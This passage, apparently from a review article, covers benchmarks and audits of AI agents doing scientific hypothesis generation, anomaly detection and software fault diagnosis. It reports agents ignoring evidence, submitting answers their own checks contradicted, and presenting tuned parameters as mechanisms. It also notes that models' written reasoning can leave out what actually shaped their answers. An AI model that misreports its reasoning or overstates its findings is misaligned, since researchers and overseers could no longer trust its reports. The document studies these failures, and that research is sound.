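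| Empty text | 16.7% | 16.8% | 1.935 | 2.002 |

Sol wrote the best hypotheses of any model tested, but it scored 23 points below a correct qualitative description on easy tasks and almost 34 points below on hard ones. Its log-likelihood on hard tasks was also worse than the 1.10 from treating all three directions as equally likely. Skills raised its agreement by less than two points. AI-Scientist-v2, a research system, reached only 59.2 percent on easy tasks and 43.8 percent on hard ones when it used Sol.

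A mismatched description scores higher than an empty text on agreement but much lower on log-likelihood. It probably leads Terra to confidently predict a direction, which is sometimes right by luck and otherwise wrong. Agreement of 40 percent is therefore no evidence that an agent understood anything about the mechanism.

The agents scored lower partly because some runs produced no usable hypothesis. Each configuration produced between 214 and 289 valid outputs out of 300, and the rest received the score for an empty text. An agent with 214 valid outputs and an overall agreement of 35 percent would average about 42 percent on the hypotheses it wrote. Sonnet scored below the mismatched descriptions on hard tasks, but this doesn't prove that its hypotheses were worse than irrelevant ones, because the score also counts invalid outputs.

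Terra is a language model and can misread a hypothesis. It chose the wrong direction in 12 to 17 percent of comparisons after reading a correct qualitative description, but in only about 3 percent when the description included equations. Most of the errors therefore probably occur because a description in words doesn't fully determine what the hypothesis predicts. Even a correct hypothesis should score only in the eighties if it is written without equations.

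### Supplying the evidence

To find out where the agents went wrong, Xie and colleagues repeated 40 tasks with two kinds of help. In one version, the agent received summaries of how the response varied across conditions. In the other, it had to keep structured notes and reread them before writing its hypothesis. The notes covered its findings, the conditions under which each held, the supporting evidence and possible refutations.

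The summaries raised agreement by 10.0 points for both Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and improved the log-likelihood. Note-taking raised agreement by only 1.9 and 2.1 points. The summaries contained no new observations, so the agents had evidently overlooked patterns in data they already had, and notes can't preserve patterns the agents never found.

Overlooked evidence is only part of the problem, because agents given summaries still scored below the correct descriptions. They knew how the response varied but often couldn't work out what process would make it vary that way. Similarly, agents studying the synthetic organisms usually came across evidence that could distinguish between the possible faults and still named the wrong one. Finding the evidence seems to matter more in MechHypoBench than it did with the organisms, perhaps because an agent has to choose which of many possible patterns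 to look for in a large table.

The 10-point gain is imprecise because small sets of tasks can give quite different results. Sol's agreement was 64.6 percent on all 120 easy tasks but 47.1 percent on a subset of 20 that the researchers used for another comparison. Testing the same tasks with and without summaries removes some of this variation.

### Planted defects in real measurements

MechHypoBench tests whether an agent can explain a whole dataset, but not whether it notices that something is wrong. The *DISCERN* benchmark (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, September 2026) tests both abilities, using defects planted in real measurements from public life-science datasets.

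The 203 tasks cover three levels of research. At the data level, the agent checks a dataset for defects such as contamination or mismatched genome versions. At the analysis level, it must obtain a valid result despite misleading data or unsuitable software settings. At the hypothesis level, it receives a file of evidence and may propose an explanation. Huang and colleagues score the levels separately, so a mistake at one doesn't lower the score at the next.

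Eight models each faced 71 data-level tasks that contained either a defect or something easily mistaken for one. The 568 results show how often agents notice a problem and attribute it to the wrong cause:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis and appropriate action | 56.2% |
| Noticed a problem but named the wrong cause | 21.7% |
| Correct diagnosis but no action | 7.9% |
| Missed the problem | 1.4% |
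| Partial diagnoses, abstentions and other outcomes | 12.8% |

Excluding the mixed last row, agents noticed a problem in 85.8 percent of cases and named the right cause in 64.1 percent. When they noticed a problem, they named the right cause about 75 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, by far the oldest and weakest of the models, produced 35 of the roughly 123 wrong diagnoses. Without it, the share of cases with a wrong diagnosis falls from 21.7 to about 18 percent.

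Results differed sharply between fields. Agents named the wrong cause in about half of the cases with detectable defects in three areas: screens that disable genes one by one, measurements of RNA in single cells, and maps of chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. In the other five areas, the share was between 4.7 and 12.5 percent. Every model handled duplicate records correctly, but finding duplicates is almost the same as naming the fault. In single-cell data, by contrast, a cell that seems to express the genes of two cell types may be two cells stuck together or one cell contaminated with stray RNA.

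The miss rate of 1.4 percent is low partly because the agents tended to flag datasets whether or not they were flawed. Huang and colleagues included eight sound datasets, and the models correctly accepted them in only 19 of 64 evaluations. GPT-6 Astra accepted one of the eight and Claude Opus 5 accepted five.

Recognizing a problem also doesn't guarantee a sound result. One analysis task concerns a chemical mark that covers broad stretches of DNA. A standard program run with its default setting gives no error message, but it breaks these stretches into fragments and reports a total of 3.4 million DNA letters instead of 6.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right setting and reported 6.43 million. Opus 5 also chose it and named the problem, yet it reported 28.21 million. Across the analysis tasks with a planted problem, agents earned full credit for recognizing the problem 425 times, but in 29.6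 percent of those cases they received only half credit for reflecting its consequences in their conclusions.

### Evidence that contradicts expectations

Some of the files at the hypothesis level contain anomalies tailored to the model being tested. Huang and colleagues asked the model what it expected before showing it the evidence, and counted the task only if the evidence contradicted that expectation. Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis in 92.3 percent of these tasks. Astra never proposed one, even though the evidence in some of the tasks supported a hypothesis.

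Across all hypothesis tasks, the eight models submitted 94 hypotheses, and 46.8 percent earned no credit for novelty because they added nothing substantive to the supplied results. The best responses were much more useful. For example, one file describes a gene, DUSP4, that is nearly silent although it carries a strong chemical mark usually found on active genes. DeepSeek V4 Pro initially proposed that a second, repressive mark at the same place was silencing the gene. Reviewer models objected that one of the two measurements covered a much wider region, so the marks might not overlap.

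DeepSeek then presented repression as a possibility to test. It proposed measuring the repressive mark right at the start of the gene, and blocking the enzyme that produces the mark, which should make the gene more active if the mark is responsible. Nobody has run this experiment, so the hypothesis is unconfirmed. DeepSeek scored 95.7 out of 100 because its hypothesis was well supported and testable.

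### False results that look plausible

Agents are less suspicious of a false finding in a written summary than of the defects in DISCERN. Those defects leave traces in the data that an agent can look for, while a false finding may leave none. *InquiTree* (Cui, June 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into branching research projects. The agent chooses a subtopic and proposes a study, and the program returns either a result based on the paper or, with a set probability, a plausible but false one. Cui counted the agent as having spotted a false result if it immediately asked to repeat the study.

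When Cui showed models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many models were right only about half the time, close to chance. They could spot an even smaller share during a research project. The models were o3, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

Cui concludes that agents lose critical judgment over a long investigation because they focus on making progress and keeping their account coherent. The comparison doesn't establish this. A coin toss is the right baseline for a yes-or-no question, but during a project the agent chooses among repeating the study, moving to a new subtopic and drawing a conclusion, and it can doubt a result without asking for a repeat. Cui also reports that agents rarely repeated studies with true results. An agent that repeated 30 percent of the studies with false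 results and 2 percent of those with true ones, for example, would miss most of the false results but still distinguish them from true ones far better than chance.

The low scores may also reflect the task, because a plausible result that contradicts an unfamiliar paper may contain no sign that it is false. Even a careful scientist would then have to repeat the study to find out. Still, the agents accepted many false results that repeating the study would have exposed, and an agent that accepts a false result never looks for its cause.

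### Accurate predictions without an explanation

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), released in October, takes its anomalies from current research. The team worked with scientists on 26 problems in six fields, each starting from observations that challenge the accepted understanding. In one, two models of a planned fusion reactor agree on how well the plasma holds its energy but differ by a factor of two in the power it produces. Researchers have only partly solved these problems, so the benchmark has no complete answer key.

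An agent has four hours to run experiments, mostly in scientific simulators. It then submits an explanation, a log of its work, and a program that makes predictions. Geng and colleagues measure how accurately the program predicts withheld data. Two model judges check whether the explanation is consistent with basic assumptions of the field, and whether it supports the answers to 306 questions that the scientists helped write.

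| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions | Problems with violated assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

Fable and Astra predicted almost as well as the human solutions, but their explanations answered far fewer questions. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem, the agent with more accurate predictions had the lower insight score about 40 percent of the time. On a problem about how a roundworm searches for food, for example, an agent tuned the strengths of nerve connections until they reproduced a response, then presented the tuned values as the mechanism. MechHypoBench prevents this because Terra receives only the written hypothesis.

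The comparison gives humans an advantage because their solutions represent the current state of research, and some of the insight questions come from the same work. When Geng and colleagues gave Fable the questions in advance on two problems, insights contributed 32.5 and 15.8 more points to its combined score. Part of the gap therefore comes from Fable not knowing which consequences the graders would ask about.

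The judges, however, may have been too generous to the agents. They could run the simulator themselves to work out what an explanation implied. When they had no simulator and credited only insights that the agent had stated and tested, Fable's score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 percent. Experts who reviewed some submissions also considered some automated verdicts too lenient.

In one case from those reviews, Fable suspected the right kind of problem while working on the fusion reactor but left it unresolved. It recognized that one of its results might be a numerical artifact caused by a minimum value in the simulation, but it didn't test this by lowering the minimum.

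## Audits of how agents reason from evidence to cause

An auditor reads an agent's notes, commands and results in order and checks whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. Such an audit is necessary to find omissions like the test Fable skipped, which its predictions for the fusion reactor could not have revealed.

### What a record adds to a score

Agents with similar success rates can differ greatly in how many errors they make. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) collects 558 records of agents working on tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and literature analysis. In a pilot analysis of 363 of these records, three leading models succeeded in 84 to 89 percent of runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 made 30 times as many errors as GPT-5.4. However, an agent may correct an error before it does any harm, so the number of errors is weak evidence of whether the final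 explanation is right.

A record is more useful when an auditor can use it to check an explanation against the agent's own data. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice. The agent had to determine whether photon arrival times distinguish muons from electrons. A muon flies past in a straight line, and the light emitted toward the detector from one part of its track arrives in a sharp early burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about ten nanoseconds.

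In three of the five runs without hints, the agent calculated the share of photons that arrive in roughly the first quarter of each event. This share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons at a distance of ten meters, which separates them well. The agent attributed the difference to a sharper leading edge in the electron's light, but its own data show the opposite. In the first nanosecond, 37 percent of a muon's photons arrive, compared with 17 percent of an electron's.

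The agent's measure actually worked because electron events contain far more photons, including a few late ones that make the event longer. Suppose the main burst lasts 10 nanoseconds. Without late photons, the first quarter of the event lasts 2.5 nanoseconds. If one stray photon arrives at 60 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 15 nanoseconds and contains the whole burst. The measure therefore depends on the number of photons, which falls with distance. At 25 meters, the measure averaged 0.51 for both particles. A grader who tested it only at 10 meters would have accepted both the result and the false explanation.

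Eulig found results that looked right but had a wrong mechanism in 4 of 20 runs with Opus and 3 of 8 runs with two other models. In one of the Opus runs, the prompt included a false claim about the physics. The agent correctly rejected the claim based on the evidence, but then made its own error when it defended its choice of measure by citing a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its table gave 6.73.

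Audits have limits too. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that records of reasoning are usually too long for people to review, and that models leave out biases that demonstrably shaped their answers. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares a model's written reasoning to a phone call with a fitness trainer, in which the client can grunt and report ten crunches without doing any. An auditor can show that a conclusion contradicts the recorded data, but a sound written argument doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer. Testing that requires an experiment, such as withdrawing the evidence, as Zhang and Li did.

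### An audit in eight domains

In April 2026, a team led by the materials scientists N. M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka published an audit of agents in eight domains. The agents identified molecules from spectra, determined which ions a solution contained, inferred hidden electrical circuits, planned chemical syntheses, operated an atomic force microscope, simulated materials, built models of catalyst surfaces, and trained programs to predict material properties. The team ran three models in two simple scaffolds for a total of more than 25,000 runs. The team labeled the individual steps of 619 runs, according to Science News.

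The labels turn each run into a diagram. They mark each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment or a commitment to an answer, and arrows show which step tests, informs, contradicts or updates another. A program then searches the diagrams for patterns such as untested claims (hypotheses with no arrow to a test) and ignored evidence (results that inform no later step).

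One of the labeled runs shows an agent overriding a contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its proton NMR spectrum, in which hydrogen atoms in different surroundings produce separate signals, and the size of a signal indicates how many atoms contribute to it. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms at position 1.46, while the measured spectrum had one from only three atoms at 1.43. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester," but submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, on the grounds that simulations are approximations. That could explain the small difference in position, but not the difference between six atoms and three, because every isopropyl group has six hydrogens that contribute to this signal.

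The table gives the share of runs in which each pattern appears at least once.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis formed from evidence | 63% | 78% | 51% | 65% |
| Evidence ignored | 81% | 77% | 35% | 68% |
| Claim never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% | 53% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% | 7% |

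The agents usually started from evidence, but they seldom checked a hypothesis in more than one way. The 68 percent figure is the share of runs in which an agent left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that obtained 22 results per run and used each with a probability of 95 percent would still leave at least one unused in 1 − 0.95²² = 68 percent of its runs. Agents that gather more evidence therefore tend to score worse on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, also had the highest rate of ignored evidence.

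The labeling method probably inflates the rate further, because evidence looks ignored when an arrow is missing from the diagram. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the audited models, assigned the labels. It read each run in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss that an agent used a result much later, and it was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure of. Three experts reviewed 25 runs and agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels, but they were rating labels already in the diagram, so they could have overlooked missing arrows.

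The 26 percent for revision is also a share of all runs, including those in which no evidence contradicted the hypothesis, so it does not measure how often agents change their minds when they are wrong. In Claude's runs, revision after contrary evidence (41 percent) was more common than an unresolved contradiction (23 percent). These rates are uncertain, because the text of the team's appendix gives revision rates of 4 percent for Claude and 1 percent for GPT-4o, far below those in its table. When Gogleva and colleagues spelled out what each hypothesis predicted, models nearly always revised the refuted ones. Agents working alone may often fail to compare predictions with evidence, though the agent with the isopropyl ester did so and disregarded the result.

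Krishnan and Jablonka's team also started new runs from the recorded steps of old ones. When agents had to identify molecules or ions, the opening steps of a successful run helped little, while the late steps of a failed run cut the success rate to 12 percent or less. The rate stayed at 40 percent or higher, even after a failed start, when agents had to build a program that predicts material properties. Agents evidently have trouble abandoning a wrong line of reasoning when they have to find an explanation. For the ions, though, replaying the failed steps also used up part of a limited sample, leaving less for new tests.

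Critics could also dispute the audit's standard of reasoning, since a chemist who has run one decisive test may not need another, and few people use every reading they take. The team did not label human scientists' work in the same way, so nobody knows how often scientists would show the same patterns. Newer models have also surpassed all three models tested. The audit shows that these agents sometimes made serious errors that a final score would miss, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often current agents make them.

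### Causes invented for anomalous days

Unlike in the chemistry tasks, an auditor often has no right answer to look up and can only check whether the evidence supports the explanation. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) did this for explanations of unusual days in the lives of American college students, using phone and sensor records from three datasets, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience.

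A day counted as anomalous if a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. For a student who averages 8,000 steps with a standard deviation of 2,000, a day with 6,000 steps or fewer would count. If daily values follow a bell curve, a drop this large happens about one day in six, so many of the anomalous days may have had no special cause.

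Zhu and colleagues gave models an anomaly and three days of data and asked them to explain what happened. The smallest of three data sets covered activity, sleep and mood, the next added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the largest added context such as deadlines or location. They also compared an open prompt with a bounded one, which required the model to keep its claims within the listed evidence, mention missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty. They ran three models on 829 days with every combination of data set and prompt, which produced 14,922 explanations.

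A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each explanation for 16 forms of overreach, or claims that go beyond the evidence. Suppose a model writes that a student slept badly because she was clearly anxious about an exam, but the data include only short sleep and an exam date. The judge might flag an unsupported cause, an inferred psychological state and overstated certainty, for an overreach score of 3 ÷ 16, or about 0.19.

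| Model | Prompt | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Open | 0.121 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Bounded | 0.066 | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Open | 0.170 | 0.155 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Bounded | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | Open | 0.214 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| GPT-5-nano | Bounded | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.082 |

The scores look low partly because four of the 16 items concern timing errors, which the models almost never made. But they often described the anomaly correctly and then added a cause that the data did not support, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. With the open prompt, the judge flagged 30 to 39 percent of the items about causes, depending on the dataset.

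More data did not reliably improve scores, where lower is better. With the open prompt, the average score in StudentLife was 0.170 with the least data and 0.168 with the most. In GLOBEM, the average fell from 0.164 to 0.125, but GPT-5-nano's score rose from 0.193 to 0.215. Zhu and colleagues suggest that details such as deadlines help a model build a plausible story without showing that the story is true. Llama's score in GLOBEM fell from 0.123 to 0.016, but its explanations may not have improved, since a model that merely repeats the data would score zero.

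The bounded prompt reduced the average score by 37 to 42 percent, depending on the dataset. It cut GPT-5-nano's scores by about 60 percent but Qwen's by only 6 to 18 percent. In a few conditions where Llama already scored very low, its score rose slightly. Some of the remaining overreach was a matter of wording. Zhu and colleagues argue that "may suggest stress" still goes too far if nothing in the data concerns stress. That standard is stricter than Peirce's schema, under which stress would be a reasonable hypothesis to investigate, as long as the student understood that nobody had tested it.

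Because the true causes are unknown, the study measures whether the data support an explanation, not whether it is correct. A student whom the model called stressed may really have been stressed. The models were also small, and the check on the scoring was limited. Two of the researchers rated 100 explanations and agreed 75 percent of the time on whether there was any overreach, but they don't report how often they agreed with the model judge.

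### Making agents track their hypotheses

A bounded prompt limits what an agent claims at the end, but other researchers have tried to change how the agent reaches its claims. Krishnan and Jablonka's team doubted that a better scaffold could do this, because the choice of model accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in their results and the scaffold for only 1.5 percent. But their two scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent wrote its commands, and neither required the agent to track its hypotheses.

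*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026), published in July, presents a scaffold called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. It records every hypothesis in a permanent log, along with the probability the agent assigns to it. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as trustworthy. It can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below.

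An auditor can use the log to check how much weight the agent gave each result. In one entry, a result lowered the hypothesis's probability from 0.35 to 0.16, so the odds fell from 0.35 ÷ 0.65 = 0.54 to 0.16 ÷ 0.84 = 0.19. By Bayes' theorem, the agent treated the result as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The auditor can then ask whether the result was that informative, which ordinary notes are rarely precise enough to allow.

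Takahara and Mizoguchi had agents running GPT-5.5 investigate which crystal structures a simulation program favors and why. Some of the agents used a protocol that provides a command for updating beliefs, while others planned their work in steps and had no such command. In three runs with the protocol, 78 percent of the transitions from a piece of evidence led to a belief update. In three runs with the planning agents, 83 percent of the classified steps were tests and none updated a stated belief. Much of this contrast follows from the difference in available commands. The experiment did not test whether the protocol makes explanations more accurate.

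The agent chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence, so a complete log can still contain poor reasoning. Across three tasks, every hypothesis that the agent initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have been confident only when it had good reason, or it may have tested the hypotheses it favored less rigorously than it should have. Weaker models made less use of the protocol. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and resolved all of them, while GPT-5.4-mini proposed 6.7 and left about a third unresolved.

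A log helps only if the agent consults it before answering. EpiCompass, a system described in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), therefore shows the agent its recorded evidence and revisions when it first submits an answer. The agent can then confirm the answer, revise it or run more experiments.

The agent in *EvoSCM* also has to work out what its hypotheses, up to six causal models at a time, predict, and it chooses the experiments on which those predictions differ most. It records the predictions before it sees the result, then uses the errors to write rules about what has to change. A revised model is kept only if it also fits the earlier results. In one simulated world, the agent first hypothesized a force that weakens in proportion to distance. The predicted force was too strong at intermediate distances, so the agent added a factor that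 makes the force weaken faster, and the true law includes that factor.

This scaffold greatly improved results in Wiemann and colleagues' DiscoverPhysics worlds. The explanation score rose from 39.8 to 65.3 percent with GPT-5.4 and from 51.6 to 75.1 percent with GPT-5.5. Removing parts of the scaffold shows which ones mattered:

| Agent with GPT-5.5 | Explanation score |
|---|---|
| Complete EvoSCM | 75.1% |
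| Models rewritten freely, without specific types of edit | 70.7% |
| One causal model instead of six | 63.3% |
| Original agent without EvoSCM | 51.6% |
| Hypotheses in ordinary text instead of causal models | 48.2% |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5% |

The scaffold did no better than the original agent when it lacked either causal models or discriminating experiments. This fits the results from the synthetic organisms, where deriving the predictions was the harder step for the models. A causal model written as equations makes that step easier.

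The gain may be smaller on the full benchmark. The original agent with GPT-5.5 passed 7.3 percent of worlds on a single attempt in this comparison, whereas Wiemann and colleagues reported 21.7 percent. Every success rate over five attempts is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that the comparison covered only 11 of the benchmark's 22 worlds, and those may have been harder on average.

EvoSCM also helped agents reconstruct simulated gene networks. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the share of networks recovered without error rose from 18.5 to 77.0 percent. In all of these simulations, the agent can easily run many experiments on a system with definite rules. In a real laboratory, where experiments are expensive and measurements noisy, an agent would have far fewer chances to find out that all of its causal models are wrong.

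## Fault diagnosis in software, data pipelines and agent logs

Software is a good source of anomalies with known causes, because engineers can deliberately break a copy of a working system. They slow a disk, corrupt network traffic or overload a processor, then record which alarms go off. They can repeat this hundreds of times without harming a customer. The agent starts from the alarms and must work back to the fault. Unlike agents in the simulated worlds, it usually can't intervene, so it has to rely on what the system recorded while it was failing.

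### How a fault spreads

Many large websites consist of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. Suppose an online shop uses three of them. To build a page, the frontend gets a list of products to show from the recommendation service, which looks up their details in the product catalog. Engineers slow the catalog's disk so that a lookup takes 2 seconds instead of 0.02.

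The catalog still returns correct answers, so its error rate stays at zero and only its disk wait time rises. The recommendation service slows down because it is waiting for the catalog. The frontend times out any request that takes longer than a second and shows the customer an error page, so its error rate jumps from 0.1 to 30 percent. The largest rise in errors therefore appears in the service farthest from the fault, and restarting that service would not help.

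A trace records the path of one request and the time each service took. Here it would show the frontend waiting for the recommendation service, which was waiting for the catalog. The agent can then look for the fault itself in the catalog's metrics (regular measurements such as disk activity) and logs (messages the program writes as it runs).

Following the delay to the end of the chain doesn't always lead to the root cause. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought*, interviewed 15 developers and reliability engineers about how they trace faults. In one of their examples, which involves the same three kinds of service, a request to the frontend timed out, and only the branch through the recommendation service was slow. Calls from the recommendation service to other services also timed out, so the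 catalog could also have been the cause. But the catalog's metrics were normal, while those of the recommendation service had changed markedly. Logs from two other copies of the recommendation service also showed problems, which ruled out a fault in a single copy. The recommendation service was the root cause, because corrupted network packets had disrupted it.

### Naming the place and the type of fault

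In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (early 2026), ordinary software finds the anomalies and turns them into alerts. A language model must then use the alerts and a map of the system to name the component where the fault began and the type of fault. The researchers ran six open models on 48,000 simulated scenarios, which were variations on 300 distinct faults in two systems, MicroSS and a demonstration shop called Online Boutique. The table shows how often the first answer was correct for two of the stronger models when they explored the map with tools.

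| System | Model | Location | Type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS | Qwen 3 (32B) | 35% | 41% | 29% |
| MicroSS | Llama 3.3 (70B) | 36% | 42% | 27% |
| MicroSS | Random guessing | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Online Boutique | Qwen 3 (32B) | 10% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Online Boutique | Llama 3.3 (70B) | 4% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Online Boutique | Random guessing | 2% | 7% | 0.1% |

When Qwen found the right location in MicroSS, it also named the right fault type 83 percent of the time (29 ÷ 35). In Online Boutique, it did so only 35 percent of the time. Part of this difference is because Online Boutique has 15 fault types and MicroSS has five.

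Tools did little to improve these scores. The stronger models did about as well when they received all the data in a single prompt, and the smallest, Llama 3.2, did worse with tools. It had the right MicroSS location among its top three answers 31 percent of the time with a single prompt, 23 percent with tools, and 5 percent when it also had to write a plan first. Most of the runs that required a plan ended in an error. More data did not always help. Without metrics, the models typically found the right location 7 to 15 percentage points less often, but leaving out the traces often improved their diagnoses. The researchers noticed that long lists of slow calls distracted the models from rarer and more informative signals.

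To find out how the reasoning went wrong, the researchers defined 16 reasoning failures and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 runs. Four had the strongest association with wrong diagnoses:

- settling on one hypothesis too early, known as anchoring
- repeating steps without making progress
- selecting evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts

A run with any one of these failures was at least 45 percent less likely to reach the correct diagnosis than a run without it. The failures may not have caused the wrong answers, since a difficult fault could make a model both stall and answer incorrectly. Relying on weak evidence, which is also on the list, was associated with more correct answers, probably because the task required three hypotheses per run. A model could get the first one right and then add two poorly supported ones to reach three.

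The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### Tracing the path from cause to alarm

Newer agents find the faulty service much more often, but they still struggle to explain how the fault spread. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 investigations, in which ten combinations of agent software and model each diagnosed the same 500 faults. The faults come from RCABench, a benchmark built on a demonstration system for selling train tickets.

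For each fault, Lu and colleagues worked out the path from the faulty service to the service that raised the alarm. Every agent had to name the faulty service and draw the path. The researchers calculated one F₁ score for the services on the path and another for the links between them. In the shop example, the true path is catalog → recommendation → frontend. Suppose an agent lists all three services but links both the catalog and the recommendation service directly to the frontend. It scores 1 for services but 0.5 for links, because only the link from the recommendation service is correct.

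The path scores in this table cover only runs in which the agent named the right service.

| Agent | Model | Right service | Services on path (F₁) | Links (F₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| OpenRCA | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| TaskWeaver | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude Code | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
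| ThinkDepth.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

When ThinkDepth.ai, an open-source research agent, used a better model (Sonnet instead of Qwen), it named the right service 10.8 percentage points more often, but its scores for tracing how the fault spread barely changed in correct runs. Lu and colleagues cite a similar gap on another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, where the scores were 76.0 percent for identifying a correct service and 61.5 percent for following a verified path.

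The links score is lower than the services score partly because of how F₁ works. If an agent leaves out the recommendation service and draws a single arrow from the catalog to the frontend, it scores 0.8 for services and 0 for links, although it made only one mistake. The gap therefore overstates how much harder it is to infer links than to spot affected services.

General-purpose agents did better than those built for fault diagnosis. With Qwen, the three best general-purpose agents named the right service in 78 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 43 to 53 percent for the five specialized agents. The best specialized agent was the one Zhang and colleagues had modeled on the engineers they interviewed. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the general-purpose agents' freedom to keep querying as evidence comes in. These agents also processed about twice as much text as the best specialized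 agent, which may explain some of their lead.

Faults farther from the alarm were harder to find. Claude Code with Qwen identified the right service in 89.5 percent of cases when the fault was two steps from the alarm, but in 57.1 percent when it was five steps away. The accuracy of ThinkDepth.ai with Sonnet fell only from 88.2 to 85.7 percent over the same range. Judging by the percentages, only 21 of the 500 faults were five steps away, which is too few to conclude that distance no longer matters for stronger models.

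### Why the agents failed, and a partial remedy

Lu and colleagues examined all 154 of ThinkDepth.ai's wrong diagnoses and found that the two models, Qwen and Sonnet, failed in different ways. Qwen often failed to collect the evidence. In 64 percent of its failures, it never checked a specific component's resources or running state, such as its memory use or whether it had restarted. Sonnet more often misread evidence it had. In 86 percent of its 50 failures, it misinterpreted a measurement, which could lead it to confuse the service making a call with the service receiving it.

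Both models also made mistakes that are easy to make in the shop example. Sonnet gave too much weight to the most prominent anomaly in 42 percent of its failures, and Qwen did so in 33 percent. Sonnet also treated silence or missing data as a sign of health in 30 percent of its failures, and Qwen in 44 percent, although a crashed service also stops reporting errors.

The researchers used these findings to build DiagGuard, an add-on for existing agents. Before the first query, DiagGuard gives the agent a profile of the available data and has it go through a checklist of evidence that agents tend to skip or misread. The agent must also reconcile its answer with everything it has found before committing to it. In one test, a slow disk on a storage node showed up only as delays elsewhere. The agent blamed an advertising service whose measurements are always erratic, but when run with DiagGuard,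 it went on to check the storage layer and found the node.

DiagGuard raised accuracy in all 14 combinations of agent, model and dataset that Lu and colleagues tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Twelve of these tests used only 57 faults, so the smallest gain amounts to two more correct answers. mABC, a team of cooperating agents, gained the most, going from 2 correct answers to 22. A test with 400 incidents and five repetitions gives a more reliable estimate. In that test, the accuracy of ThinkDepth.ai with the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro rose from 43.5 to 52.5 percent.

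The agent processed 80 percent more text per incident with DiagGuard, but the extra text alone probably doesn't explain the gain. A version with only the checklist and the final check processed even more text and gained just 4.1 points. DiagGuard also improved the links score in 11 of the 12 smaller tests. Measurements were misread in 11.8 percent of runs without DiagGuard and 13.6 percent with it, so DiagGuard seems to help agents more with gathering evidence than with interpreting it.

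### Wrong data without an error message

A data pipeline can finish without raising an alarm and still deliver a wrong figure, as with the outdated exchange rates. In their DataTrace benchmark, Kwok and colleagues compared such silent errors with faults that produce an error message or a failed test. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, named the correct cause in 48 percent of 896 runs overall.

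| Symptom | Runs | Correct cause | Correct but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message or failed test | 602 | 326 (54%) | 75 |
| Silent error | 294 | 105 (36%) | 0 |

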